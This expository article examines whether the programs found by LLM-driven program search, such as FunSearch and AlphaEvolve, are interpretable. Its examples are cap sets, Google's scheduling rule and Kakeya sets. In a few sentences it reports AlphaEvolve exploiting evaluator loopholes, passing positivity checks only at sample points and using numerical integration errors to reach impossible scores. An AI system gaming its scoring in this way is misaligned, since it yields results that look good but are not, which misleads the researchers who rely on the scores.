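# Interpretability of machine-generated programs and solutions: telling elegant solutions from opaque ones

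## How machines search for programs, and what there is to understand in the result

Program search uses a computer to find an algorithm or a mathematical object that nobody has written down before. A language model (software that can write text and code after training on large amounts of both) produces variants of a program, a fixed test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Two systems from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind made the method well known. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented its larger successor. The field has grown quickly since then, and the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a catalogue of more than 180 papers.

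A search of this kind produces ordinary source code, which anyone can open, though they may not learn anything from it. An engineer who knows why a program works can decide when to trust it, repair it when it breaks, and judge whether it will work on new cases. Novikov and colleagues report that Google chose an evolved rule for assigning jobs to data-center machines over a neural network partly because engineers could interpret and debug the code and predict its behavior. In mathematics, scientific knowledge is the main goal. The mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, calls understanding an excellent approximation to the goal of the discipline.

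### The loop, step by step

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, they explain program search with a puzzle about graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. The goal is to join as many pairs of 50 points as possible without making a triangle or a closed circuit of four links. The traditional approach, local search, starts from a random graph, adds or removes one link at a time, and keeps the changes that help. Program search instead makes small changes to the text of a program that outputs a graph. The graph is the construction, meaning the mathematical object that the program produces.

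A person first has to supply an evaluator and a starting program. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate program and scores it. For a graph puzzle, this code is short. It runs the program, checks that the graph obeys the rules, and returns the number of links. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve accepts one-line functions that return a constant, and special comments in the file mark the parts the system may rewrite.

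The system then draws a parent program from its store, along with a few other past programs as inspiration, and combines them into a prompt, the text given to the language model. The prompt can also include scores, equations, relevant papers and advice from the user. The model returns a modified program, usually as a list of replacements, each giving a block of code to find and the block to put in its place. Researchers call the change a mutation, by loose analogy with biology. The model's edits follow the grammar of the programming language and build on the parent's logic, whereas random changes of characters would mostly break the code.

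Next the evaluator runs the new program. The system discards programs that crash or produce illegal output and stores the others with their scores. AlphaEvolve can also put candidates through increasingly difficult tests, so that weak ones use little computing time. The system is more likely to pick high-scoring programs as parents for the next round, but the store also keeps some variety, because a search that only copies its current best program tends to get stuck. FunSearch needed about a million samples from its language model to get its published results, while AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger models, needs only thousands.

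This kind of search no longer requires a large laboratory. OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system, takes a starting program, an evaluator and a budget of rounds. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) summarizes its operation in four steps, which are propose, run, evaluate and select. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a smaller version, a single Python script that calls a language model once per round and keeps only the best program so far instead of a population. The script broke ten records on Packomania, a public list of the best known packings, for $28.

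### What the score measures

Suppose the search on the 50-point puzzle succeeds. The best possible answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 links. One program might print those links from a stored list. Another might generate them from a rule a few lines long. A third might find them by brute-force search, trying very many graphs with little use of the problem's structure. The evaluator counts 175 links in each case and gives all three programs the same score.

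Clarity affects a program's score only if the people designing the search include it. Novikov and colleagues mention an optional mechanism in AlphaEvolve in which a separate call to a language model can grade a program's simplicity. The grade can then be used alongside the other scores or as a filter. FunSearch has a mild built-in preference for shorter programs, but it applies fully only among programs with identical test results.

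An evaluator can also reward unwanted solutions. Georgiev and colleagues saw their system exploit loopholes in the problem setup. For instance, if an evaluator checks whether a function is positive only at sample points, a function that dips below zero between them can pass.

Even a legitimate gain in score can have several causes. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four program-search systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. They point out that a better score may reflect a new algorithmic idea, retuned numbers in an old one, a recombination of ideas the language model had already learned, or overfitting, meaning a fit to the particular test that does not carry over to other cases. Tuning numbers was the most common kind of edit in their data. On the mathematical tasks, the best program at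 the end of a typical run was a third longer than the starting program and contained 1.7 times as many numeric constants.

They then checked how much the tuning mattered. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and let a standard tuning routine adjust only the constants, over 24 trials. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the best score the full run later reached. Fifteen comparisons is a small sample, and runs of 100 rounds are short beside AlphaEvolve's thousands of model calls, so the proportions may well differ in larger searches. But the result fits the fact that winning programs often contain constants with no visible justification except that they scored well.

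### Four things one might understand

People who ask whether anyone understands a machine's discovery can mean the construction, the program that outputs it, the search that found the program, or the reason it works. Williamson recounts a case that shows how much understanding can differ among these four.

He and his collaborators were studying the possible orderings of the numbers from 1 to *n*. These orderings form a graph in which two orderings are linked whenever swapping two of the numbers turns one into the other. The graph contains hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of the square and the cube, and the group wanted to know how large their dimension can be. Their evaluator ran each candidate program for values of *n* from 10 to 50 and averaged the dimensions of the hypercubes it produced. FunSearch found much larger hypercubes than the group expected. An internal version of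 AlphaEvolve then ran overnight and found a program that did far better still, apparently for every *n*.

The construction is the hypercube, a set of orderings that anyone can list and check without knowing where it came from. The program is the Python code that outputs the list. The search is the history of prompts, variants and scores that led to the code. The reason is whatever fact about orderings guarantees that hypercubes of this size exist. The morning after the run, the mathematicians had the hypercubes and the code but did not know why the code worked.

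Finding a reason then took several days of what Williamson calls decompiling, which means turning the Python program into something with human meaning. They found a natural hypercube whose dimension grows like *n* log *n*. The dimension cannot be much larger. A hypercube of dimension *d* has 2^*d* corners, each corner must be a different ordering, and only *n*! orderings exist (*n*! is the product 1 × 2 × … × *n*). So *d* cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of *n*!, which also grows like *n* log *n*. For *n* = 10, *d* can be at most 21.

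Evidence from Pelleriti and colleagues suggests that the record of a search usually does not explain the winning program. They took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best program and sent the same prompt to a language model ten more times for each. The new programs nearly always ran and typically recovered about three quarters of the original score, but they were almost never the original program. The winning program was therefore one of many that could have served. On the mathematical tasks, a typical final program was only six steps from the starting program in a run of 100 rounds, so most of the log records programs that did not lead to the final one.

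How much the program matters depends on the task. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the evolved program searches for one good construction within a time limit. Georgiev and colleagues accept that this process may be hard to interpret, because mathematicians can still study the construction it finds. In generalizer mode, the program must produce a construction for every problem size, so the code may itself contain the general pattern. In other cases, the program itself is the intended result. Google's scheduling rule, for example, is a heuristic, a rule that usually gives good answers without guaranteeing the best one. Engineers need to understand the rule and why it does well, because a past assignment of jobs to machines is of little further use.

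### Readable, interpretable, elegant, opaque

A program is readable if a reader can follow what each line does, and interpretable if a reader can say why it works and predict how it will behave on new cases. An elegant program is short for what it achieves and relies on a property of the problem that a reader can state. An opaque program works and may be readable, but reading it does not reveal why it works.

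Writers on program search often treat readable programs as if they were interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, insist on the distinction. They examined evolved rules for packing items into bins and found that people could read the rules, but that even experts found them largely opaque. They rely on a definition by the machine-learning researcher Been Kim and colleagues, under which a method is interpretable if its users can predict its output accurately and without much effort.

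An invented example shows the words at work. The task is to add up the first *n* whole numbers, 1 + 2 + … + *n*, and the evaluator tests every value of *n* from 1 to 100. Four programs come back. (The dots in the first stand for entries left out here, and the library in the third is imaginary.)

```
def table(n):
    return [0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, ..., 5050][n]

def loop(n):
    total = 0
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
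        total = total + k
    return total

def library(n):
    return mathlib.sum_to(n)

def formula(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

All four get every answer right, so all four get the same score.

The table is as readable as code can be, and a reader can predict exactly what it will do. It gives correct answers up to 100 and an error at 101. But nothing in the table explains why the entry 5050 is there, or lets a reader rule out a misprint. The table is therefore opaque, and being able to predict what a program will do is different from being able to say why it works.

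The loop is immediately interpretable because it carries out the definition of the sum. A reader can see that it will be right for any *n*, and that it needs a billion additions when *n* is a billion. Few people would call it elegant, because it uses no property of the sum beyond its definition.

The library call keeps the program short because the code that computes the answer is in the library. The call's name makes its purpose clear, and a reader who trusts the library can predict the answers. But the reader cannot tell from this line whether the library uses a loop, a formula or another table with a limit.

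That leaves the formula, which is correct and fast but rather puzzling to someone who hasn't seen it before. It multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result, and the code doesn't show why this gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*. You can see why by writing those numbers in a row and the same numbers backwards underneath, so that each column adds up to *n* + 1. There are *n* columns, so the two rows together add up to *n*(*n* + 1), and one row adds up to half of that. For *n* = 100, the two rows add up to 100 × 101 = 10,100, and one row to 5,050. The formula is elegant to a reader who knows this pairing, but otherwise about as opaque as the table, although unlike the table it works past 100. Interpretability therefore depends partly on the reader, which makes it hard to measure from the code alone.

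The pairing also works beyond the original task. If the numbers in 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19 are written in reverse order underneath, each of the five columns adds up to 22, so the two rows total 110 and the original sum is half that, 55. Herrmann and Pallez call an idea scientifically interesting when it gives insight into why a method works, can be communicated independently of the code, and can guide the design of methods beyond the original setting. The pairing argument easily meets that standard, while the table falls far short of it.

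A stricter evaluator would solve only part of the problem. Testing *n* = 101 would rule out the table, and timing the programs on a very large *n* would penalize the loop. But if the library uses the formula internally, the library call and the formula will give the same answers on every test and run at nearly the same speed, and no test of outputs can check whether anyone knows about the pairing.

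## Why a program can explain more than a bare answer: the FunSearch case

FunSearch is the best-known case of people learning something from a machine-written program beyond its score. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues read one of its winning programs, spotted a symmetry that nobody had used before, and rebuilt the search around it to get a better answer. They claim that programs tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions, meaning bare lists of numbers. In *FunSearch*, the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, Alhussein Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) compare the programs to scientists showing their working. The comparison is a little loose, because a program shows how to rebuild the answer but not how the search found it.

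### The cap set problem

Each cell in a 3 × 3 grid has two coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Three cells form a line if their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. The rows, columns and diagonals are all lines, and so are sets that wrap around the edge, such as (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The grid has 12 lines. A cap set is a set of cells that contains no complete line. The cells (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a cap set, and adding any fifth cell would complete a line. For example, (2, 2) lies on a line with (0, 0) and (1, 1). No cap set on this grid has more than four cells.

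The same definition works in any number of dimensions *n*, where a point is a string of *n* digits. In four dimensions the points correspond to the 81 cards of the game SET, and the largest cap set has 20 of them. Mathematicians know the maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. The eight-dimensional case has 6,561 points and so 2^6561 possible sets, far too many to search by brute force.

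Mathematicians also want to know how quickly the maximum grows. Suppose it grows roughly like *C*^*n*. The points made only of 0s and 1s form a cap set of size 2^*n*, so *C* is at least 2, and it cannot exceed 3 because there are only 3^*n* points. In 2017 Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that *C* is at most 2.756. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) raised the best known lower bound on *C* from 2.2174 to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades.

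### A fixed skeleton and an evolved priority function

FunSearch searches for a program that builds a cap set, rather than for the set itself. People write most of the program as a fixed skeleton, which builds the set greedily, taking the best-ranked point at each step and never undoing a choice. The language model rewrites only one function, `priority`, which takes a point and returns a number.

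The skeleton computes the priority of every point and starts with an empty set. It adds the point with the highest priority, strikes out every point that would now complete a line, and repeats until no points remain. The score is the size of the finished set. The result is a valid cap set whatever numbers the priority function returns, so a bad function can make the set small but not invalid.

The search begins with a function that returns 0 for every point, and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order. On the 3 × 3 grid, it therefore takes (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), after which every other point is blocked. In eight dimensions, the same procedure selects the 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Finding a larger set requires a function that puts the points in a better order.

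The skeleton affects how often the search succeeds. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried asking for programs that output the whole ordering at once. On one of their harder tasks, none of five such runs found a full solution, while the standard setup succeeded in two of five.

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) stresses that nobody tells the language model what the problem is. Its prompt contains two earlier priority functions and an empty third one to fill in. The model cannot explain why a set is large, so any explanation has to come from the people who read the code.

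### Reading the set of 512

The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512, which it did in only four of 140 runs. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical paper, points out that a single example, which anyone can check, is enough to prove that a cap set with more than 496 points exists. The example alone therefore doesn't explain why such a set exists.

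Romera-Paredes and colleagues then tried to work out the set's structure. In the program's list, the first 128 points contained no 0s, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero digits, and the last 128 had exactly five. A set has no order, so this pattern was visible only because the priority function had sorted the points.

There are 256 points without a 0, and the set contains half of them. To find out which half, the researchers went back to the code, where the priority depended heavily on whether digits in mirror positions matched. With the positions numbered 0 to 7, the mirror pairs are 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. The 128 points are exactly those in which at least two of these pairs match. For example, 11212221 has two matching pairs and is in the set, while 11212222 has only one and is not.

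The 256 points without a 0 form a cap set by themselves, because three digits that are each 1 or 2 add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all equal. No other point can be added to this set, because every point containing a 0 lies on a line with two points already in it. Leaving out half of the 256 points makes room for 384 others.

The explanation is still incomplete, because the researchers' cleaned-up construction needs a list of 24 allowed patterns for the points with four nonzero digits and another eight for those with five, and they give no rule that generates the lists. They note that the construction closely resembles the Hill cap, the 112-point set in six dimensions, and this resemblance might help someone extend the construction to higher dimensions.

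### The symmetry that improved the search

The set of 512 does not improve the bound on *C*, because the eighth root of 512 is only about 2.18. Mathematicians get better bounds from admissible sets, which are collections of digit strings that describe how to combine small cap sets into much larger ones. FunSearch looked for admissible sets in which every string has length *n* and exactly *w* nonzero digits, and no two strings have their nonzero digits in exactly the same positions. Any three strings must also have a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a nonzero digit. The strings 002, 020 and 200 are a small example. A full-size admissible set has one string for every possible choice of *w* positions, which makes 792 strings for *n* = 12 and *w* = 7.

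FunSearch found a full-size set for *n* = 12 and *w* = 7, and this alone raised the bound to 2.2184. The priority function behind it is about a dozen lines long. It goes through the twelve positions of a string, numbered 0 to 11, and subtracts a penalty for each nonzero digit. It subtracts more for certain pairs of digits four places apart, wrapping around from the end of the string to the start. The function treats positions alike if they have the same remainder after division by 4. Positions 0, 4 and 8 therefore form a group, as do 1, 5 and 9, and the function never compares digits from different groups.

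Suppose positions 0, 4 and 8 form a group containing the digits 1, 1 and 0. Each 1 lowers the priority by 1, and the pair of 1s lowers it by another 0.98^30, or about 0.55, for a total of 2.55. Rotating the digits to 0, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 1 gives the same total, because the two 1s are still neighbors in the cycle. Rotating the digits within a group never changes the priority. The code does not explain why it uses 0.98 and 30, but a reader can see the symmetry without knowing the reason.

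To see the pattern more easily, the researchers reran the search with a small penalty for functions that gave high priorities to strings the skeleton later had to skip. The resulting function was longer than the original but showed the grouping more clearly.

A symmetric priority function does not guarantee a symmetric set, since the skeleton may skip some strings and not their rotations. The researchers therefore checked the set itself, and it was symmetric too. They guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist and rewrote the skeleton to look for nothing else. Up to rotation, only seven groups of three digits can occur in such a set, so a string of 24 digits becomes a string of eight symbols. This cuts the number of possible strings from 3^24, about 282 billion, to 7^8, about 5.8 million. Much longer strings came within reach, and the bound rose again:

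| Length *n* | Nonzero digits *w* | Strings found | Full size | Lower bound on *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 792 | 792 | 2.2184 |
| 15 | 10 | 3,003 | 3,003 | 2.2194 |
| 21 | 15 | 43,596 | 54,264 | 2.2200 |
| 24 | 17 | 237,984 | 346,104 | 2.2202 |

Success was much more common here than with the set of 512. All 15 reported runs, five each for lengths 12, 15 and 24, beat Tyrrell's bound. For comparison, the researchers ran 1,024 copies of a conventional solver for at least 50 hours each. It failed to find the full-size set for *n* = 12, even with extra constraints that Tyrrell devised by hand.

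### Why short programs favor structured objects

Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the symmetry appeared because FunSearch favors short programs, and a counting argument shows why that might be. Specifying an arbitrary set of points in eight dimensions takes 6,561 yes-or-no choices, one per point. That makes 2^6561 possible sets, but there are only 2^1000 1,000-bit programs, so almost no set has a program that short. The few that do must have some regularity that lets a few instructions replace thousands of separate choices.

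Symmetry is an obvious regularity of this kind. A loop that applies one rule to every group of digits is shorter than a separate rule for each group, and it tends to produce symmetric output. Language models have also learned from code written by people, who often use loops. Adam Zsolt Wagner (2025), in *Finding interesting mathematical objects with ML*, adds that the constructions mathematicians care about often have short descriptions.

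The runs on admissible sets support this account. Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets for *n* = 12 and *w* = 7 have the symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one. Three runs are a small sample, but three full-size sets picked at random would all be symmetric less than one time in a million.

Davis objects to a version of the argument that appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. He notes that a program of about 40 lines could compute the true maximum for any dimension by brute force, given an absurd amount of time. If FunSearch were searching for the shortest program, it should output a program like that.

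This is a good objection to the strict mathematical claim, but FunSearch gives a cap set program only 30 seconds to run and changes only the priority function, so brute force cannot succeed in practice. One can still make the narrower claim that, among fast priority functions, the short ones tend to treat many positions alike.

The argument also applies only to problems that have structured answers. Novikov and colleagues suspect that programs that construct an answer directly work best when the answer is highly symmetric, and that custom search programs work better otherwise.

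### The data-center scheduling rule

The main example from engineering is Google's rule for assigning jobs to data-center machines, which AlphaEvolve evolved from the one already in use. If a machine runs out of memory while much of its processor is free, no further job can use the free part, and engineers call it stranded. The rule tries to prevent this by scoring each machine for each incoming job. Let *c* be the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. The score is

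−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and a higher score is better.

This formula is short enough to analyze by hand. The sum *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favors machines on which the job would use the same fraction of the free processor capacity and the free memory. If a job would take half of each on one machine, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take half of the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory on another machine, the score drops to −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The other two terms, *c* and *m*, favor machines with plenty of room. A reader can say roughly why the rule works and predict many of its choices, though the formula alone doesn't show why the four terms should have equal weight.

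During the search, a simulator scored candidate rules on records of past workloads. The best rule also beat the existing one on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google deployed it across all its data centers. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. The scheduler uses the rule only to rank machines that can already run the job, so a poor score may waste capacity but cannot put a job on a machine where it does not fit.

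Readability was only part of the reason Google preferred this code to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues report that the code was also easier to deploy and performed better. Google therefore gave up no efficiency for readability, so the case does not show how much the company would have given up.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) finds the gain impressive but thinks Google has published too little for outsiders to evaluate it in depth. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* also notes that independent researchers have no access to the production systems. The 0.7% figure therefore comes from Google's own measurements, although anyone can examine the formula.

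### How far the case goes

The claim that programs are more interpretable than raw solutions sets a low bar, because a list of 237,984 digit strings explains almost nothing. The program that generates this list takes square roots of digits and multiplies by powers of 0.95 and 0.02, and it is hard to say why these operations should help. The researchers' detailed explanation is of the earlier function, which gave 2.2184. The record set is symmetric because people had rewritten the skeleton to enforce symmetry.

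The published code is also tidier than what the search produced. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say they removed unused lines, renamed some variables and added comments. The function for *n* = 21 still has a line that always adds zero, because it multiplies by a variable that starts at 0 and never changes.

In *FunSearch*, a talk about the system he helped create, Omar Fawzi (2026) restates the case modestly. One slide is titled "Programs can be more insightful," and another shows a raw list beside a program labeled "simplified by hand." Fawzi also uses the term "actionable interpretability," which suggests judging an explanation by what researchers can do with it. The symmetry does well by that standard because it raised the bound from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

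Davis considers this exchange between the program and Ellenberg, who collaborated on FunSearch, the most interesting part of the project. Ellenberg said of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something." Davis agrees that the exchange depended on readable code, so it could not have happened with an opaque neural network. But he gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit, and warns that several exciting successes in the history of AI in mathematics were not followed by others.

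The code may not have been necessary for the discovery. Anyone who suspected the symmetry could have used a short script to check the bare list of 792 strings for it. The program was useful because reading it suggested what to test, which helps a lot when nobody knows what to look for.

Later work gives some evidence that such observations can help other searches. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, ran a different program search on the same problems. In the prompt, they told the language model that the score depends on how digits relate to their neighbors and to the digits in mirror positions, the same mirror relation that helped explain the set of 512. They report that such a hint greatly helps the search. They matched the 512 and raised the lower bound on *C* slightly, to 2.2203. Their record came from a program with interchangeable parts that allow about 10^15 versions. An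 automatic procedure picked the best version it could find, so the score is the only explanation for the choice of parts.

Only four of 140 runs found the set of 512, a result that *Large Language Models as Optimizers* cites as part of a reproducibility crisis. This is a serious concern for anyone planning to rely on the method, since a single run would probably have failed. But the low success rate does not cast doubt on the set itself, which anyone can check point by point.

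Mathematicians have since improved the bound much further without program search. Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175, and Lu (2026) then proved in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* that *C* is greater than 2.2292. This improves on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch improved on Tyrrell's. Older constructions, including those based on admissible sets, require their small building blocks to be free of lines, which Lu identifies as a weakness. Lu's construction allows lines inside the blocks and uses a two-color marking of positions to help keep lines out of the finished set. FunSearch could not have found this idea by evolving priority functions, because its skeleton committed it to admissible sets.

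## Programs that search for a solution instead of constructing it

FunSearch could change only one function in a program skeleton written by people. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of code and run them for hours, so an evolved program can search for a good construction by any method that fits in the time allowed. Such a program may contain no description of the construction. Georgiev and colleagues used this approach, called search mode, as their standard way of finding constructions in their 2025 study of 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team needed a day or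 two, often in fields they did not know well.

### How search mode works

The evaluator gives each program a fixed time limit, say 100 seconds, and the best construction so far. The program tries to improve that construction until the time runs out, and its score is that of the best one it finds. Later programs start from the improved version.

Early in a run, programs that explore widely tend to score best. Once the construction is good, most large changes make it worse, and programs that make small adjustments suited to the problem score better. The final construction often comes from a chain of specialized programs, each starting from the previous one's result.

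This approach gets higher scores mainly because it is faster. A call to a language model takes far longer than checking one graph or one set of points. If the model writes a program that outputs a construction directly, each call yields a single candidate, and ordinary local search can try far more in the same time. If the model writes a search program instead, that program may test millions of candidates in its 100 seconds.

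The researchers came to this idea after a failure. Their first problem was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, and they had AlphaEvolve propose functions directly. Because each call gave them only one function, they also scored thousands of simple variations on it. These fixed variations restricted the search, and AlphaEvolve kept finding very irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. On several similar problems, search mode with a narrower class of functions beat all the previous bounds.

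Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge "a potential loss of interpretability in the search process." A chain of programs makes this worse than a single program would, because someone who reads the last program learns only how a nearly finished construction was slightly improved. To learn where the rest came from, they would have to read all the earlier programs.

The individual programs can also be hard to follow. The Tammes problem asks how to place *N* points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. The evolved programs often treated certain small values of *N* case by case and then ran an optimization procedure. Some of these became long and obscure, depending on how much search time the researchers allowed. Prompting for shorter procedures or allowing less search time helped.

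### Learning from the construction alone

What the researchers can learn from a finished construction depends on whether it has a pattern that a person can recognize.

Some constructions have no obvious pattern. One problem asks how closely the convolution of a function with itself, a kind of running overlap between the function and its mirror image, can resemble a plateau. The score cannot exceed 1, and other mathematicians had reached about 0.902. AlphaEvolve raised this to 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps, which the researchers call highly irregular and difficult to plot. A reader can learn little from 50,000 unexplained step heights except that a score of 0.961 is possible.

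Other constructions have a pattern because people suggested it. Georgiev and colleagues wanted to choose as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid without any three forming an isosceles triangle, including flat triangles. An earlier team had found 110 points. They suspected that 112 were possible, because the best known sets for the 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 grids had 28 and 56 points, but months of attempts had failed. Georgiev's team studied the earlier sets and wrote in the prompt that good sets are probably close to having fourfold symmetry, that the axes of symmetry may miss the center of the grid, and that most of the points probably lie near the edge. After a few days, AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points.

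In another case, the mathematicians corrected a mistaken belief after seeing AlphaEvolve's constructions. The problem concerned polynomials of degree *n* whose roots add up to zero, and their critical points, where the derivative is zero. The sum of the fourth powers of the critical points' absolute values is divided by the same sum for the roots. The researchers believed that this ratio could be as high as (*n* − 2)/*n*, which is 0.6 for degree five, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested that the maximum is lower whenever *n* is odd. Its best polynomials had only two different roots, each repeated as close to *n*/2 times as possible.

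One example of degree five has the root 2 three times and the root −3 twice. The fourth powers of its critical points (2, 2, −3 and −1) add up to 114 and those of its roots add up to 210, so the ratio is about 0.543. When the researchers inspected such polynomials, they saw what they had overlooked. Reaching (*n* − 2)/*n* requires roots of equal size, but in the key case of real roots, an odd number of them cannot have equal size and add up to zero unless they are all zero. Another mathematician, Tang, later proved that the lower limit is correct.

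Google DeepMind's announcement (2026) quotes Terence Tao, another member of the team, as saying that quick tests of this kind greatly improve mathematicians' intuition about which constructions are best. The polynomial example supports his claim, though a company's own announcement can be expected to include praise.

Tao also wrote a paper based on work on the arithmetic Kakeya problem, although the programs behind it were opaque. Let *X* and *Y* be random whole numbers that may depend on each other. The entropy of a random quantity measures how much information it takes to record it. The problem is to find the largest possible entropy of *X* − *Y*, as a multiple of *h*, when *X*, *Y* and *X* + *Y* each have entropy at most *h*. The multiple cannot exceed 2, because *X* and *Y* together determine *X* − *Y*. Mathematicians had shown that the true limit lies between 1.77898 and 1.8334. AlphaEvolve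 improved the lower bound only in the eighth decimal place, but in a version that also restricts *X* + 2*Y*, it raised the lower bound from 1.61226 to 1.668.

The researchers then asked for code that could handle hundreds of other combinations of *X* and *Y*. When they plotted the resulting distributions, many looked like bell curves on a grid. This shape suggested a general construction, which they used to study *X* + (*a*/*b*)*Y* for any fraction *a*/*b* other than 0 and 1. They proved that the limit is below 2 by an amount roughly proportional to 1/log(2 + |*a*| + |*b*|). AlphaEvolve's distributions directly inspired one half of the proof, and the other half came from a guess that the researchers confirmed with existing methods. The original question about *X* − *Y* is still open, though *A New Record for the Katz-Tao Sum-Difference Exponent* (2026) lowers the upper bound to about 1.8263.

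### Programs that must work at every size

In AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, the evaluator runs each program on many problem sizes and averages the scores, so a program that finds one excellent construction by luck raises its average only slightly. The researchers hoped AlphaEvolve would solve small cases, find a pattern in the answers and write a program that extends it.

They tested this on a classic puzzle about stacking *n* identical blocks of width 1 at the edge of a table so that the top block sticks out as far as possible. The prompt hid much of the context and included the scoring code. Within one or two rounds, AlphaEvolve produced a correct program that worked down from the top block. It placed each block so that the average position of all the blocks above it was half a width further out than its own center, which balances them right on its edge. In a stack of four, the blocks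 stick out past their supports by 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8, from the top down. These add up to 25/24, so the top block lies entirely beyond the edge of the table.

The next program replaced this recursion with harmonic numbers, the sums *H*ₘ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. With the blocks numbered from 0 at the bottom, block *k* sticks out past the table by

(*H*ₙ − *H*ₙ₋ₖ₋₁)/2

With four blocks, this is (*H*₄ − *H*₃)/2 = 1/8 for the bottom block and *H*₄/2 = 25/24 for the top block. The program also subtracts a tiny constant because the evaluator rejects a stack balanced exactly at its limit.

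Both programs build the same stack, so the evaluator scores them equally. But the recursion helps a reader see why the stack stays up, while the formula shows that enough blocks can reach any distance, because *H*ₙ increases without limit.

The puzzle is a weak test of discovery, since its answer is well known and the language model may have recognized it from the scoring code. On some famous inequalities in the same study, AlphaEvolve produced the best function almost immediately, and the researchers attribute this to the model's memory. The hypercubes that Williamson's group studied are better evidence, because nobody expected them. Even so, the program was about 50 lines long. Quanta Magazine reports that it became short enough to analyze only when Ellenberg noticed that about five lines suffice if *n* is a power of 2.

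### From a program to a formula and a formal proof

The most complete success in generalizer mode concerns Kakeya sets. The problem uses arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, where counting wraps around from *p* − 1 to 0, so three-dimensional space has *p*³ points (*x*, *y*, *z*). A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible.

AlphaEvolve found a small set that works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let *g* = (*p* − 1)/4, and call a number a square if it equals some number times itself modulo *p* (0 counts too). The set contains three kinds of points:

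- points for which *y* + *z* + *x*² + *g* and *y* − *z* + *x*² + *g* are both squares
- points with *x* = 0 for which *y* + *z*² is a square
- points with *x* = 0 and *z* = 0

School algebra shows why this set contains a line in every direction. If a line passes through (0, *r*, *s*), and *y* grows by *b* and *z* by *c* each time *x* grows by 1, then the first expression equals *x*² + (*b* + *c*)*x* + *r* + *s* + *g* on that line. This is the square of *x* + (*b* + *c*)/2 for every *x* if *r* + *s* + *g* is the square of (*b* + *c*)/2. Similarly, the second expression is always a square if *r* − *s* + *g* is the square of (*b* − *c*)/2. These two equations can be solved for *r* and *s* for any *b* and *c*, so the set contains a line in each of these directions. The points with *x* = 0 supply the directions in which *x* does not change.

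The same description explains the size. About half of all numbers modulo *p* are squares, so about a quarter of the points pass both tests in the first line of the list. The exact size is *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8, which is 53 of the 125 points when *p* = 5.

AlphaEvolve's scores showed only that the set was small for the primes tested, so the researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google system that writes mathematical arguments in ordinary language. Deep Think derived the formula for the set's size and a proof, and the researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, another Google system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In a 2025 discussion on the Lean community's chat site, Kim Morrison describes a wider pattern of people forming conjectures from AI-driven experiments and successfully passing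 them to systems that write Lean proofs.

The gain over earlier work was tiny, since the best previous construction already had the terms *p*³/4 and 7*p*²/8. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a deep topic in number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. The four-dimensional set turned out to match a published construction almost everywhere, up to trivial changes of variable, although the researchers had not given AlphaEvolve that paper.

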